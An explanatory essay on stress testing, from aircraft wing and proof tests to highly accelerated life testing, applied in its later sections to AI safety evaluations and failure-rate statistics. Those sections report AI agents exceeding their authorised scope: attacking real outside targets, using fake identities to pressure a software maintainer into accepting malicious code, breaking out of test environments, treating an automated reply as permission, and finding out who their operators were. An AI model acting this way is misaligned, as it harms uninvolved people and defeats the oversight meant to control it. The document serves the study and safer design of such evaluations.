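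The A380 wing ruptured at 1.45 times limit load, an Airbus spokeswoman said, according to the Associated Press' *Airbus Sees No Delay to A380 Service* (2006). HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* quotes a report in which Airbus's head of engineering put the rupture between 1.45 and 1.5. The often-repeated shortfall of 3.3 percent is relative to the target of 1.5 times limit load (5 divided by 150), and it equals five percentage points of limit load.

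The A380 wing had carried limit load before it broke. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that Airbus's computer model had estimated the breaking point to within 3 percent. The article also suggested that the wing broke early because efforts to save weight had left no room for error in the test.

Airbus did not plan to repeat the test. FlightGlobal quoted Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, as saying there was already enough evidence "to prove that the wing is good". Airbus turned to structural analysis and to improving the wings then in production, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus has to prove A380 wing is compliant after early 'rupture'*. Its engineers designed metal strips to strengthen the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the wing. A *Flight International* report, copied into the forum thread *A380 modification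 because of the test results*, put the added weight at 30 kg for wings already built, including 14 kg of bolts.

The strips were an interim measure. The aviation journalist Max Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus was fitting them to aircraft on the production line while it worked on a permanent change, which would machine the extra strength into the parts themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had by then approved the approach but not the modifications.

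EASA later certified the A380. A participant in another forum thread, *The A380 wing*, wrote that the authorities had accepted Airbus's evidence as equivalent to a wing test. A forum post is weak evidence of what regulators decided, but such a decision would fit the FAA's guidance, which does not automatically call for a second full test after a break below ultimate load.

The case for accepting such evidence is good because the test produced measurements over nearly the whole range of loads, the wing broke in one area, and the model came close to predicting the break. But the model overestimated the wing's strength by about 3 percent, and Airbus then needed analysis to show that a strengthened wing would carry about 3 percent more. The argument holds only if the engineers corrected the model with the test data, or if the strips added comfortably more strength than was missing.

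After a test exposed a weakness where the 787's wing joins the body, Boeing engineers fitted reinforcements at 34 places, Aerospace Testing International reported. They repeated the limit-load test in November 2009, and the aircraft passed at 150 percent of limit load the following March. An FAA engineer who spoke anonymously to the *Seattle Times* in 2019 expected Boeing's solution for the 777X to be closer to Airbus's. The engineer said that a failure so near the target barely counted, and that Boeing could strengthen the weak area and prove by analysis that this was enough.

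The 777 broke above the required 150 percent of limit load and the A380 broke below it, but their breaking loads differ by only about 6 percent. If 777 airframes had a mean strength of 154 percent of limit load and a standard deviation of 3 percent of that mean, about one in five would break below 150 percent. The A380's early break therefore does not show that its design was much weaker.

A static test also does not assess fatigue. EASA's *Wings* (2012), a safety directive, records that a separate full-scale fatigue test of the A380 found cracks in the front spar, a main beam of the wing. Boeing is running such a test on a 777-9, the first model of the 777X. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) reports that the test had simulated more than 63,000 flights by July 2026 and is meant to cover three lifetimes.

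### Proof testing every unit

A proof test avoids the problem of the unrepresentative specimen because it covers every unit sold. In countries that follow the rules of the C.I.P., an international firearms body, every civilian gun goes to a proof house before sale. Technicians normally fire two cartridges loaded to produce 25 percent more pressure than the maximum for ordinary ammunition, or 30 percent more for pistols and revolvers. They fire only two because more would overstress the gun. They then take the gun apart and check it for hidden damage.

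This procedure is valuable because of the parts at the weak end of the strength distribution. A part like those in the earlier comparison of load and strength might have an average strength of 150, with a standard deviation of 22.5, and a highest load in service that averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The same method then gives a failure rate in service of about 2.1 percent.

Now the manufacturer loads every part to 125 and scraps those that break. A strength of 125 is 1.11 standard deviations below average, so 13.3 percent of the parts break in the test. To find the failure rate of the rest, the manufacturer multiplies the share of parts at each strength above 125 by the chance of a load exceeding that strength. The results add up to 0.022 percent of all the parts made. Dividing by the 86.7 percent that survived the test gives a failure rate of 0.025 percent, or about 1 in 3,900.

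The test raises the average strength only from 150 to about 156, but it removes the weak parts that would have accounted for about 99 percent of the failures in service. A higher proof load removes more of them, but the manufacturer also has to scrap more parts.

| Proof load | Parts that break in the test | Chance that a surviving part fails in service |
|---|---|---|
| No test | None | 2.1 percent (1 in 47) |
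| 110 | 3.8 percent | 0.45 percent (1 in 220) |
| 125 | 13.3 percent | 0.025 percent (1 in 3,900) |
| 140 | 33 percent | 0.0002 percent (1 in 560,000) |

The last figure is not very reliable, because it depends on the extreme end of the bell curve for loads. But some of the benefit does not depend on how strength is distributed. A part that can carry 125 will fail only under a load above 125, which with these figures happens 0.62 percent of the time, or about once in 160. No batch of survivors can have a higher failure rate than this. An ultimate-load test on one airframe does not guarantee any such limit for the next airframe.

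All of these figures assume that the test does no damage. If the proof load weakened every surviving part by 10 units, the failure rate after a test at 125 would be 0.38 percent, about fifteen times the rate in the table. That would still be better than no test. If each part lost 25 units, 5.7 percent of the survivors would fail in service, and the manufacturer would do better to skip the test. An overload can also make metal last longer, which misled the engineers who tested the fuselage of the de Havilland Comet airliner.

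The part also has to stay as strong as it was on the day of the test. Corrosion or fatigue can weaken parts that passed, so owners of cranes and pressure vessels may need to repeat the test during service. The proof load must act on the part as service loads do, because pulling on a hook shows little about whether it will survive being twisted.

### Finding the limits of a prototype

In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), engineers try to make a prototype fail. *Let HALT Improve Your Product* (Electronic Design, 1999), by Eugene Hnatek of the computer maker Compaq, describes and advocates the method. Engineers start with small assemblies such as circuit boards and power supplies, then test larger assemblies and finally the whole product. A complete product usually tolerates much less stress than its parts.

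Testers generally begin with cold, then heat, rapid changes between the two, vibration, and finally temperature and vibration together. Leaving the most destructive stresses until last lets them learn more from each prototype. They keep the product running throughout so that they can see when it stops working properly. For electronics, they may also vary the supply voltage or clock speed.

At each step the engineers look for two kinds of limit. At the operating limit, the product stops working correctly but recovers when they reduce the stress. At the destruct limit, it stays broken. Temperature has an upper and a lower limit of each kind. The results for a small controller board might look like this (the figures are invented, and vibration is in g, or multiples of the acceleration due to gravity):

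| Stress | What happens | What the engineers record |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, in steps of 10 °C | Works at −40 °C; freezes at −50 °C and restarts when warmed | Lower operating limit between −40 and −50 °C |
| Heat, in steps of 10 °C | Resets at 100 °C and recovers; stays dead after 130 °C | Upper operating limit between 90 and 100 °C; upper destruct limit between 120 and 130 °C |
| Vibration, in steps of 5 g | Signal drops out at 30 g and returns; a capacitor snaps off at 45 g | Operating limit between 25 and 30 g; destruct limit between 40 and 45 g |
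| Temperature cycles with vibration | A connector works loose at 20 g | Destruct limit no higher than 20 g when the stresses combine |

The last row shows why engineers combine stresses. Vibration alone did not damage the connector at 20 g, but repeated heating and cooling loosened its grip.

Next, the engineers find the cause of each failure. The capacitor may have snapped because it is tall and stands on two thin wires. When they glue it to the board and repeat the vibration test, something else breaks at 60 g. They continue until a further fix would cost more than it is worth, or until they reach a basic limit of the materials, such as the temperature at which the plastic softens.

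Some failures can be fixed without a stronger part. Hnatek describes a controller board that produced data errors and system crashes at low temperatures. The developers traced the problem to signal timing and corrected it by changing the programmable logic. When they put the modified boards through HALT again, they found much wider margins.

Hnatek advises engineers to treat every failure as relevant, even though many would be unlikely in normal use. The advice makes sense if "relevant" means worth investigating.

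The National Research Council defines the operating limit as the stress beyond which failure mechanisms appear that would not occur under typical conditions. Hnatek's fellow practitioners define it by whether the product recovers. A product could recover from a failure that would not occur under typical conditions, so the two definitions can give different limits for the same board. The definition based on recovery is easier to apply in a laboratory, because anyone can see whether the board restarts, but it doesn't show whether the same failure could happen to a customer.

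### Screening units on the production line

HALT improves a design, but manufacturing can still introduce faults. A highly accelerated stress screen (HASS) briefly stresses production units to expose faults such as poor solder joints. Hnatek describes such a screen under an older name, environmental stress screening, and says engineers should base its stress levels on the HALT results.

A typical screen has two stages. Engineers first take the unit beyond its operating limit, but well short of its destruct limit, to turn any hidden flaw into an actual fault. They then lower the stress to a level where a sound unit should work and check whether this one does. For the board in the table, they might heat it to 105 °C, then test it at 80 °C. Without the limits from HALT, they would have to guess how far they could go. But those limits come from only a few prototypes, so a level that was safe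 for the prototypes may still break sound units from the factory.

Like a proof test, the screen removes weak units before sale. But its users accept that it uses up part of every unit's fatigue life. Hnatek therefore asks manufacturers to show that the screen exposes real defects without breaking good units or using up too much of their life. Manufacturers can check the damage by putting sound units through the screen repeatedly. If the units survive twenty passes, and each pass does about the same damage, one pass probably uses no more than a twentieth of their life.

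Hnatek also reports results for five board designs that Compaq's Tandem Division was producing in 1997. Most units of the three mature designs passed the screen, while the two newer designs had many more failures. After screening, all five did about equally well. Hnatek plausibly concludes that the screen was finding hidden defects, but the comparison does not show how many of the rejected boards would have failed in customers' hands. Only field records could show that. He recommends continually reviewing the screen's value and suggests that a manufacturer may be able to drop it once nearly every unit passes.

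### Does surviving HALT demonstrate reliability?

Hnatek lists a longer average time between failures and lower warranty costs among the benefits of HALT. The reasoning is that a product with fewer weaknesses ought to fail less often. Some advocates go further and treat surviving the test as a measurement of reliability.

*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, disputes the claim that highly accelerated tests can demonstrate a product's reliability. Advocates of this claim assume that one known failure mechanism dominates and that raising a particular stress accelerates it. They expose a few units, sometimes from a batch made before full production, to a single stress far above normal. If few or none fail, they conclude that the product has demonstrated a certain level of reliability in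 normal use.

A bracket that survives twice its service load seems very unlikely to break at its service load, which is the reasoning behind the proof test. But a proof test clears only the units that went through it. Extending the result to other units requires knowing how the probability of failure changes with stress, and the Sandia report objects that this relationship is often uncertain.

Two hypothetical products show how much the failure rate can depend on the variation in strength between units. Both have an average strength of 220 and will meet a stress of 100 in normal use, but the standard deviation of strength is 20 for product A and 60 for product B. If an engineer tests three units of each at a stress of 200, all three will survive about 60 percent of the time for product A and 25 percent of the time for product B, so this result would not be surprising for either. But in normal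 use, about 1 in a billion units of product A would fail, compared with 1 in 44 units of product B.

Three survivors therefore aren't enough to tell an excellent product from a poor one. An engineer who calls the product highly reliable has assumed a narrow spread, which the test has barely checked. If units survived an even higher stress, the engineer would still know very little about the spread.

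An advocate could reasonably reply that engineers often know something about the spread from similar products or from the physics of the material. In those cases, the reliability claim rests on that knowledge as well as on HALT. Failures are also more informative than survival. If five units of product B broke at stresses from 140 to 300, the engineer would have good reason to doubt that its strength varied as little as product A's. Hnatek's own advice to test as many units as possible until they break is better in this respect than the practice the Sandia report criticises.

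Neither side disputes using HALT to find weaknesses. The Sandia report notes wide agreement that breaking a few units, finding the causes and changing the design can be useful. The National Research Council agrees and asks defence contractors to give the Department of Defense a record of the stresses applied, the failures found and the changes made. The Council describes a separate procedure for checking whether a product meets its target, the reliability demonstration test, in which engineers run a number of units for a set time under normal operating conditions. They usually test components or subsystems because they would need too many complete systems.

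## Testing AI systems under harsher conditions than deployment

Evaluators can run the same AI model hundreds of times, whereas a shortage of specimens limits wing tests. But evaluators have difficulty deciding which runs are harsher, because most of the conditions they vary can't be measured in units, and some variations change the score without making the test more severe.

### The conditions that evaluators raise

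Most of these tests raise one or more of six conditions.

| Condition | Question the test answers | Where the condition occurs in ordinary service |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | What can the model do, and what will it do, when no outside filter stops it? | Inside AI companies and among trusted testers |
| Wider permissions | How does the agent use access that its task does not require? | On computers whose owners give an agent full control |
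| Longer tasks | What can the agent achieve with more time, and does it keep to the rules throughout? | In projects that run for days |
| Conflicting goals or pressure | Does the agent break a rule when obeying it means failing the task? | In any task that turns out to be impossible |
| Adversarial users | How much effort does it take to make the model misbehave? | In any chatbot open to the public |
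| Fine-tuning toward misuse | Does a safeguard survive further training by someone who wants to remove it? | In any model that people can download and retrain |

A condition outside one product's operating envelope can be inside another's. A bank's internal assistant may never face a determined attacker, but a public chatbot certainly will, so testing the chatbot with adversarial users tests it under conditions it will meet in service.

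The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found in work on longer tasks that lifting the cap on the computing an agent could use changed the agent's measured capability. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly released protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

To test models against adversarial users, AISI measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Still, a result in hours of expert work is easier to compare across models than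 a score under "pressure", because it has a unit.

Testers switch off safeguards to measure what the model itself can do. If a filter blocks every dangerous request, they cannot tell whether the model would have succeeded at the task.

Evaluators often make several conditions harsher at once, as engineers combine heat and vibration in highly accelerated life testing (HALT). This finds more failures but makes it harder to tell which condition caused them. Both AISI tests described next have this problem.

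### The 122 runs with internet access

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. The testers gave the agents open internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker could. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally detect and block attacks.

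AISI counted 19 distinct actions, in 10 runs, that went beyond the scope of the test and were aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. The worst incident involved an agent that tried to get an open-source project to accept malicious code, using fake identities to put pressure on a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
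|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Runs are a better unit of exposure here than actions. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16 percent, but only 8 percent of the runs went wrong, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not fully independent, as separate bracket tests would be. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and material.

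The instructions also contributed to this behavior. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explicitly say how agents could use the open internet. But in some runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

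The failure rate depends on how failure is defined. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that AISI found every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. AISI defined cheating as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. That includes shortcuts that affect nobody outside the test, so the figure is compatible with one bad run in 35.

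### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a test for this kind of failure in which nothing could reach a real network. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.

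The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. In each scenario, the agent faced a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people the agent dealt with. Most runs began with a summary of the failed attempts, like the summaries agent software writes when a task gets too long for the model's context window. This let the researchers test behaviour late in a long task without running the whole task.

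The researchers divided the behaviour into stages: researching an outside project, preparing code on the agent's own machine, creating a fake identity, influencing a reviewer and delivering malicious code. Only the last three affected anyone else. The headline rate counts only runs in which the agent delivered malicious code. Language models graded the runs using instructions that the researchers had validated against human review.

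GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 was tested on only some of the scenarios. The rates for these scenarios are lower bounds because some runs used up their budget at an earlier stage, often while the agent was still trying to create an account.

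The researchers had a model write the scenarios from descriptions of situations likely to produce the behaviour, much as a HALT engineer chooses stresses likely to break a board. The 29.2 percent is therefore not an average over security work in general. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a similar set of 100 simulated scenarios, which AISI built to find out how common the July behaviour was.

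Souly and colleagues also examined how the agent handled permission, using ten scenarios that had produced the most failures in early testing. GPT-6 Astra asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82 percent of these runs. The test software always replied with the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of the runs, the agent treated that message as permission. Such messages are standard in agent testing, but here the message replaced a person who could refuse, a safeguard that many deployed agents have.

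### What the rates say about the released product

OpenAI lists several layers of protection for its released models: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that watch the system, and offline detection, which looks for misuse separately from the live conversation. AISI turned off the cyber classifiers, and offline detection plays no part in a simulated run. The 29.2 percent figure therefore measures how GPT-6 Astra behaved in those scenarios without most of the protections outside the model.

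Souly and colleagues think the missing safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not measure how much. The rate in the same scenarios would fall to about 1.5 percent if the classifiers stopped 95 of every 100 such attacks, and to nearly 15 percent if they stopped half. The rate for ordinary customers would differ from both figures because it also depends on how often such situations arise, and customers seldom ask an agent to solve a security challenge it has already failed several times.

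The result shows that OpenAI cannot rely on the model's own restraint in these situations, so the outer layers have to work. It also supports a comparison between models under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra failed 4.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, although part of the gap may be because Astra's outputs more often described the situation as a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

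OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its figures could be accurate even though AISI ranked the models differently. OpenAI's simulation covered everyday work, while AISI's concentrated on one kind of job at its most frustrating. Astra may well be safer than Sol on most tasks and more dangerous on a few, so a developer who knew only one of the rankings could easily choose the wrong model for a particular job.

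A test can also be harsher than deployment in one respect and gentler in another. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168.

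The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to the intrusion. It also lacked recent software patches, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. These gaps made it easier to attack than a well-defended company. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide could improve the agents' results. A 100 percent success rate in this range therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on success against a real company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

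### When the score changes but the test is no harsher

An evaluator who adds pressure to a test often changes other conditions too. They may run the model inside a scaffold of other software, or have it answer in free text instead of choosing from a list. These changes can affect a safety score by themselves.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, giving 60,112 scored evaluations. Gringras registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

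One scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another uses several model instances. Each lowered the safety score by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. A third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate workers and combines the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

The likely reason is that the map-reduce software usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The workers answered an open question, and a final step that could see the options turned their answers into a choice. Nobody had made the questions harder or put the model under pressure.

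The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, where a higher score is better, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so it would be hard to call the scaffold a harsher condition.

Gringras then ran a smaller experiment, with 4,400 evaluations, to compare answer formats on otherwise identical questions.

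| Benchmark | Format with the higher score | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Free text | 19.6 |
| Bias | Free text | 4.8 |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | Multiple choice | 9.2 |

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free text. The differences therefore come from the whole measuring procedure and do not show that a model becomes less biased when it writes in sentences. Gringras found that scoring refusals by keyword would have changed four of five findings. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

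Turning on an ordinary feature can have a similar effect. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 safety and bias questions to one OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and the API. They asked each question three times in each setting, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. Web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Up to 21 percent of the questions got inconsistent answers when repeated in the same setting.

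An evaluator can measure the effect of pressure on a model only if the tests with and without pressure use the same software, answer format and scoring. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90 percent of multiple-choice questions without pressure, and to 80 percent of questions when it is put under pressure inside an agent and answers in free text. The scores differ by 10 points, but if the change of format alone would have raised the score to 95 percent, the pressure lowered it by 15.

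### The objection that the scenarios are artificial

The programmer Simon Willison said the attacks on real targets in the July incident were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given the open internet access and lack of classifiers. If the set-up made the outcome predictable, the outcome may be better evidence about the set-up than about the model. AISI partly accepts this criticism, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. The same objection applies to the simulated scenarios, which were designed to provoke a particular failure.

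However, something about Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra clearly contributed too, because other models behaved differently in the set-up. Five of the seven models in the July runs took no unsanctioned action, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack in the simulation. The July comparison is imperfect because the faulty prompt may not have affected every model equally.

The main argument for testing in extreme scenarios is that ordinary use reveals rare failures too late, when other people's software might already be compromised. Even a simulation of 54,000 ordinary tasks would have a 58 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks.

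AI companies and their outside testers work under these supposedly artificial conditions. They run models without classifiers on difficult tasks, sometimes with internet access. AISI warns that harm may arise when capable agents in such settings act beyond their authorised scope. The July runs were fairly close to normal use for an AI company's own research staff.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the failure rate to predict how often customers will see failures, but it doesn't justify ignoring the failures. Control runs can show how much a failure depends on the scenario. Each run in the table below changes one feature of the harsh test.

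| Control run | Change from the harsh test | What a large drop in failures would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | The agent can succeed within the rules | Most failures came from facing an impossible task |
| Explicit rule | The instructions state what is out of scope | The agent had misread an unclear boundary |
| Human refusal | A person answers "no" to requests for permission | The agent had treated an automated reply as consent |
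| Safeguards on | The classifiers run as they do in deployment | The deployed product would block most of the failures |
| Routine work | The agent has the same tools and permissions but an ordinary job | The failure is rare outside demanding scenarios |

Souly and colleagues ran the second of these controls on their ten worst scenarios by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 percent) to 4 of 49 (8 percent). Unclear instructions therefore accounted for most of the attacks in those scenarios, and a developer can easily clarify them. But unclear instructions cannot account for the remaining four attacks. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 percent, and even 2 percent is high for an agent that has received an explicit prohibition.

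OpenAI's 54,000 coding tasks resemble the routine-work control, but they do not properly match AISI's test because the tasks and the definition of failure were different. A matched control would give the agent the same simulated computer and internet connection, assign it a routine task, and grade the result in the same way. If the agent still occasionally attacked an outsider, it would be very hard to dismiss AISI's result as artificial.

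### Keeping the test inside its own limits

AI evaluators need to limit the damage a failure can do, as manufacturers do when they fill a pressure vessel with water before testing it. A model that fails without safeguards can harm people uninvolved in the test, and this happened several times in 2026.

Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards included in released versions. Help Net Security recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported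 further cases in August from two outside testers, including AISI.

AISI's own incident involved no escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the discovery. AISI deserves credit for responding quickly, but monitoring built for the evaluation could have detected the behaviour sooner.

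Zero Energy shows the value of an outer barrier. A mistake in its router let the agents reach internal services from the start, which spoiled part of the test. But AISI ran every evaluation without internet access, so the agents could not carry the attack outside.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends that evaluators relax selected safeguards inside an inner sandbox while keeping in force an outer boundary that the agent cannot change. They may let an expected failure continue inside the sandbox to see what the agent does next. They must stop the test if the activity could affect real people or systems, if it exceeds agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

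Stopping the agent may not stop other programs it has started, work it has scheduled for later or tasks it has delegated to other agents. Lu therefore advises evaluators to keep records of everything an agent starts, cancel all of it together, and use an independent check to confirm that nothing is still running. Even a complete shutdown can't recall information that has already left the test environment.

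Containment can make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot download the tools a real attacker would use, and a simulated internet contains errors that the agent may notice. Contained environments also leak information more easily than evaluators might expect. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to conceal where the agent was running. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

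Since the July incident, AISI has said that it will require testers to justify internet access each time rather than allowing it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. The solvability checks should improve both the test's measurements and its safety, because an accidentally impossible task adds pressure that the evaluator did not choose.

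The company with the coding agent could test it the same way. To learn what the agent does without its monitor, testers could switch the monitor off and let the agent merge code, but only in a copy of the company's repository that contains fake passwords. The agent would run in a container with no internet access, and a separate system that the agent cannot alter would record every command. Before the first run, the testers would write down the conditions for stopping the test, including any attempt by the agent to connect to a machine outside the container.

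## Counting failures and bounding the rate

Before the first run, the company with the coding agent also has to write down how it will count failures. If it decided what to count after seeing the results, it could greatly change the failure rate it calculates from that count.

### Setting the counting rules

With a good definition of failure, two people who read the same record reach the same verdict. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use a clear one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. A language model has to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time that test takes can leak information about the secret. A program checks the code, so the verdict requires no human judgement.

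Most failures are harder to define. If the company worries about its agent reading production passwords, it could count every attempt to open the password file or only the attempts that get past the monitor. Counting only the successful attempts measures the monitor as well as the agent. The company should record both counts, but decide beforehand which rate has to meet its target.

Crash rates for self-driving cars show how much the definition of a failure can matter. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, records that Google's cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, seven of them too minor to require an official report. That is 8.5 crashes per million miles, or 3.1 counting only reportable crashes. Human drivers had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or about 3.8 with an estimate of unreported ones included. The cars look more than four times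 worse than people if all their crashes are compared with only the reported human ones, but slightly better if only their reportable crashes are compared with all human ones. A fair comparison counts the same kind of crash for both, which gives a ratio of about 2.2 for all crashes and 1.6 for reported ones, but there were too few crashes to draw a conclusion from either. The problem persists because US regulators require developers of automated cars to report crashes under a different standard from the one used for police records, as Kusano et al. (2023) point out in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*.

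The unit of exposure should match the opportunities for failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that flight-control systems are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. For a reactor's emergency shutdown system, they suggest using the probability that it fails when needed. A coding agent that could go wrong at any step will fail more often in a run of 200 actions than in a run of five, so a failure rate per run measured on short tasks would be too low for long ones.

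Failures and exposure must also be counted in the same unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, but users receive individual responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24 percent (four bad responses) to 1.2 percent (twenty).

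Kaur also warns against counting every message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again, preferably with a different expert.

How to count repeated failures from one cause depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose 30 of the company's test runs fail because the same misleading comment in one file leads the agent to the passwords. These count as one finding in a search for weaknesses, but as 30 failures in an estimate of the failure rate, because each run could have done harm. Repeated attempts within a single run count once if the run is the exposure unit.

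The company may then correct the comment and want to remove the 30 failures from the record. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The company should therefore keep the old count and start a new one for the repaired version.

### The zero-failure bound

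Many tests of rare failures end with no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be very high, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one run succeeds is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

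(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in n independent rollouts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 rollouts, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 rollouts without a failure.

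A report of zero failures is more useful when it includes an upper bound on the failure rate. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study that found no instances of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 rollouts of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If the rollouts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 930.

The 95 percent confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were 0.15 percent, only one in 20 tests of 2,000 runs each would have no failures. For 99 percent confidence, a tester replaces the 3 with 4.6. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components, which lowers the figure to 0.7. Two companies with identical results could therefore publish bounds that differ by a factor of more than six because they chose different confidence levels.

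The bound does not directly give the company's chance of getting through its first month without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini estimate such chances with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test result with what the tester believed beforehand. They find that if the tester starts with no useful knowledge of the rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. Similarly, after *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about *n*/(*n* + *m*).

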